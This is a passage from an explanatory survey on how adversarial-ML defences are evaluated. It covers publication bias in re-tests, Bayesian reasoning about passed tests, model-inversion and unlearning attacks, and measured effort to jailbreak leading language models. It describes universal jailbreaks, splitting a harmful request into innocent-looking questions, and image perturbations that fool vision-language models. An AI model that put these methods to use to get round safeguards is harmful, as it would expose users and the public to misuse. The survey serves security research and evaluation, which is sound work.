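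Designers' habits would bias published results even if bugs were as likely to understate a defence's strength as to overstate it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 evaluations contain a bug, and that ten of these bugs make the defence look stronger than it is and ten make it look weaker. A designer with a disappointing result will probably check the code, find the bug and fix it, while a designer with an excellent result has little reason to look. If everyone behaves this way, only the ten bugs that make a defence look stronger will reach publication, even though nobody has been dishonest.

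An error in enforcing the bound instead makes the defence look weaker than it is, as happened in the first re-test of the self-ensemble. In this case, it is the re-tester who has little reason to look for the bug. Other mistakes can also favour the attacker. A re-tester may rebuild a defence wrongly from its description and so break a different defence from the one proposed, or a judge model may count harmless answers as harmful.

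But these errors are easier to catch, because anyone can measure the finished images or texts and run them on the real defence, whereas a failed attack leaves only the program to check. A published break therefore deserves more trust than an equally careful published defence, as long as the re-testers released the finished images or texts and used the designers' own model.

### What the failure counts support

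Athalye's team broke seven of nine defences in 2018, Tramèr's team thirteen of thirteen in 2020, and Nasr and colleagues twelve of twelve in 2025. The combined figure of 32 out of 34, or 94%, does not describe any real population of defences.

Only the 2018 sample was close to a census, and the other two teams picked their defences by hand. All three teams also defined failure broadly, counting Defense-GAN, which still had 55% accuracy after a partial break, and mixup inference, which lost only about 13 points. Carlini was on all three teams and Tramèr on two, so the counts partly measure what a small group of specialists can do.

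The samples are also small. Even if the thirteen defences had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would extend down to 75%. For twelve failures out of twelve, the lower limit would be 74%.

Selection probably inflates the count of broken defences. Re-testers tend to choose papers that are prominent or look suspicious, as Carlini did with AI-Guardian. Failed re-tests may also go unpublished because they are hard to turn into papers, and nobody knows how many there have been. If half of 100 re-tests succeeded, and re-testers published every success but only one in ten failures, the literature would contain 50 broken defences and 5 intact ones. The published share of broken defences would then be 91% instead of 50%. Tramèr's team avoided this problem within their own study by publishing a result for every defence they had picked.

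A count of breaks can also be too low, because a defence that survives one re-test can fall to the next, as the self-ensemble did after appearing to withstand AutoAttack.

The type of defence is a better guide to whether a claim will hold up than any overall failure rate. The two ICLR 2018 defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, and the other seven failed. Croce and Hein's broader 2020 sample included many adversarially trained models, and only 13 of 49 lost more than ten points. A new method that cleans the input, adds randomness or detects attacks therefore has a much worse record behind it than a new variant of adversarial training.

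Neither acceptance at a leading conference nor an adaptive attack run by a defence's own designers establishes that the defence works. This narrower conclusion holds even though the cases were hand-picked, because there are dozens of clear counterexamples and a few would be enough.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a new defence works, given that it passed a test. Call a defence sound if its published figure would survive the best attacks with little loss. Let $s$ be the share of new defences that are sound and $q$ the share of unsound ones that pass the test anyway. If every sound defence passes, then

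$$\Pr(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{s}{s + q(1-s)}$$

The inputs in this example are assumed for illustration, not measured. Of 1,000 new defences, 100 are sound. If a weak test passes all the sound defences and 60% of the 900 unsound ones, 640 pass, and 100 of those (16%) are sound. If a stronger test still passes all the sound defences but only 5% of the unsound ones, 145 pass, and 100 of those (69%) are sound.

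The starting share is the least certain input, so the table varies it:

| Assumed share of sound defences | Chance of soundness after the weak test | After the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 29% |
| 10% | 16% | 69% |
| 30% | 42% | 90% |

Passing the weak test multiplies the odds that a defence works by only $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, while passing the strong test multiplies them by 20. But a reader who starts out very sceptical should still doubt a defence that has passed the strong test.

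The value of $q$ also depends on how the designer used the test. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until a particular attack fails pushes $q$ towards 100% for that attack. At 100%, a pass gives no evidence, and the chance that the defence is sound stays at 10%. Passing two independent weak tests would raise that chance from 10% to 24%, but similar attacks usually fail on the same defences, so adding more attacks of the same kind would raise it less.

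Calling a test "adaptive" does not bring $q$ down to 5% either. Ten of the thirteen defences from 2020 had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. A low $q$ is more plausible when outside specialists attack the finished defence and have shown that their attack works on a similar model where the answer is known.

### Privacy and unlearning

Researchers have found the same problem in defences that protect training data. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct private data from a trained model. In the usual test, the model recognises faces, and the attacker has its weights and a generator that produces realistic faces. The attacker adjusts the generator's input until the model confidently identifies the generated face as a chosen person. A separate classifier is then used to check whether the face resembles that person.

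A low reconstruction rate can mean that the model keeps its data private or that the attack failed. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that most published tests had reused one attack with fixed settings, even against defences that interfere with the gradients it needs. They tried two changes: a different loss function and a learning rate ten times higher. These are some of the results on FaceScrub, a standard collection of face photographs:

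| Model | Faces recovered by the standard attack | By the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |

NegLS had suppressed the gradients that the standard attack followed, but one of the replacement losses keeps a useful gradient even when the model's confidence is very high. In tests with one network design and two face datasets, the changes increased leakage in 25 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was an experimental model designed to trade adversarial robustness for privacy.

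The undefended model also leaked more, so comparing each defence only with its own earlier score exaggerates the damage. On FaceScrub, NegLS's advantage over the undefended model shrank from 72 points to 28, but TL-DMI kept 51 of its 67 points. On CelebA, another face dataset, NegLS's advantage grew from 12 points to 34, because the new attacks helped far more against the undefended model than against NegLS. But Smith and colleagues used the same few changes against every model, and an attack built for one defence might recover more.

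The success measure was unreliable too. When the team replaced the separate classifier with an adversarially trained one, one model's score on the same drawings rose from 43.0% to 90.1%, while the undefended model's score fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. The team treats neither classifier as ground truth. The two seem to rely on different features, and the adversarially trained one gives more weight to visible facial structure.

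In these experiments, the models that better resisted adversarial examples also tended to leak more recognisable faces. This may be because a robust model's gradients reflect meaningful features such as eyes and mouths, which a face generator can use. The team leaves open whether a practical defence could avoid this trade-off.

Machine unlearning tries to remove something a model has learned. It once meant removing the influence of a single training example, and exact methods exist for that. With language models, the target is usually a whole topic, such as how to make biological weapons, and the developer wants to keep the rest of the model's knowledge of biology. Rando and colleagues cite several studies showing that a model can stop producing information that is still in its weights. A model's failure to answer therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, just as an attack's failure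 doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. This is why the first TAR model's low score on hazardous biology was misleading.

Nasr and colleagues cite six papers on unlearning as part of the same trend. They also cite cases involving backdoors, poisoned training data and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in the training set. A list of broken methods shows that the problem occurs in several areas, but not how often it occurs, because the list omits the methods that worked.

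### Is language-model security improving?

In an ICML 2026 paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that after a decade of slow progress on defending against small changes to images, researchers have moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The success of adversarial training is closely tied to how strong the available automatic attacks are. For images, PGD was strong enough to use in training. Language models have no automatic attack as good, so developers mostly train on attacks they already know. Safeguards against fine-tuning are harder still, because the attacker can change the model's weights, which often outnumber the input values by about a thousand to one. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat an earlier test exactly.

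The paper sets out four opposing views:

- **Researchers are finally working on the real problem.** Small changes to images were always a stand-in for real attacks. Researchers could invent equally tidy problems for text, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but have mostly chosen to face attackers without artificial limits.
- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent.** An image classifier must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers altogether. The paper replies that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.
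- **Several imperfect layers may be enough.** Rando's team agrees that layered systems and secrecy have protected users. They object that such systems are too complex and opaque for outsiders to test properly.
- **Newer models are already harder to attack.** The team accepts that this may be true in general, but says that it mostly reflects average-case gains.

Average-case security depends on how often ordinary attacks succeed, while worst-case security depends on whether a determined attacker can find any attack that succeeds. Rando's team believes worst-case security has barely improved.

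Official testers have measured how much work it takes to break a system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards together with leading AI companies. Its first public overview, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes attacks on two leading systems released six months apart. The testers sought a universal jailbreak for each system, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. The older system took an expert 10 minutes to break, using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took over 7 hours and required a new attack.

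That is about 40 times as much effort, which is a real obstacle for many attackers. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The testers still found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, and answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it doesn't establish a general trend.

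Progress was much weaker elsewhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In data from a public attack contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on their defences.

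The difference between average and worst cases also explains two findings that seem to conflict. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that prompt injections had become less successful over time, but that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A developer could then fairly report that the system stops about 93% of attacks, even though an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

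Developers' own figures usually describe the average case. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore fails to refuse about a fifth as many requests as Sol. These figures don't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new jailbreak, and an attacker can reuse any old ones that still work.

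In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests. The results probably differ because OpenAI's percentage covers the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the whole product, including the separate classifiers that watch for misuse.

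The two models that withstood attack are the best sign so far that defences have improved beyond the average case, but a failed attack gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to break them. The claim that there has been no progress looks too strong if making attacks harder counts as progress, though these measurements don't contradict that claim if the aim is a system that no determined attacker can break.

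Safeguards against harmful requests also leave other weaknesses in place. In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues altered images using ordinary PGD on public image models. The altered images fooled six commercial vision-language models in 22% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task and the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help here, because the model misreads the picture and answers accordingly.
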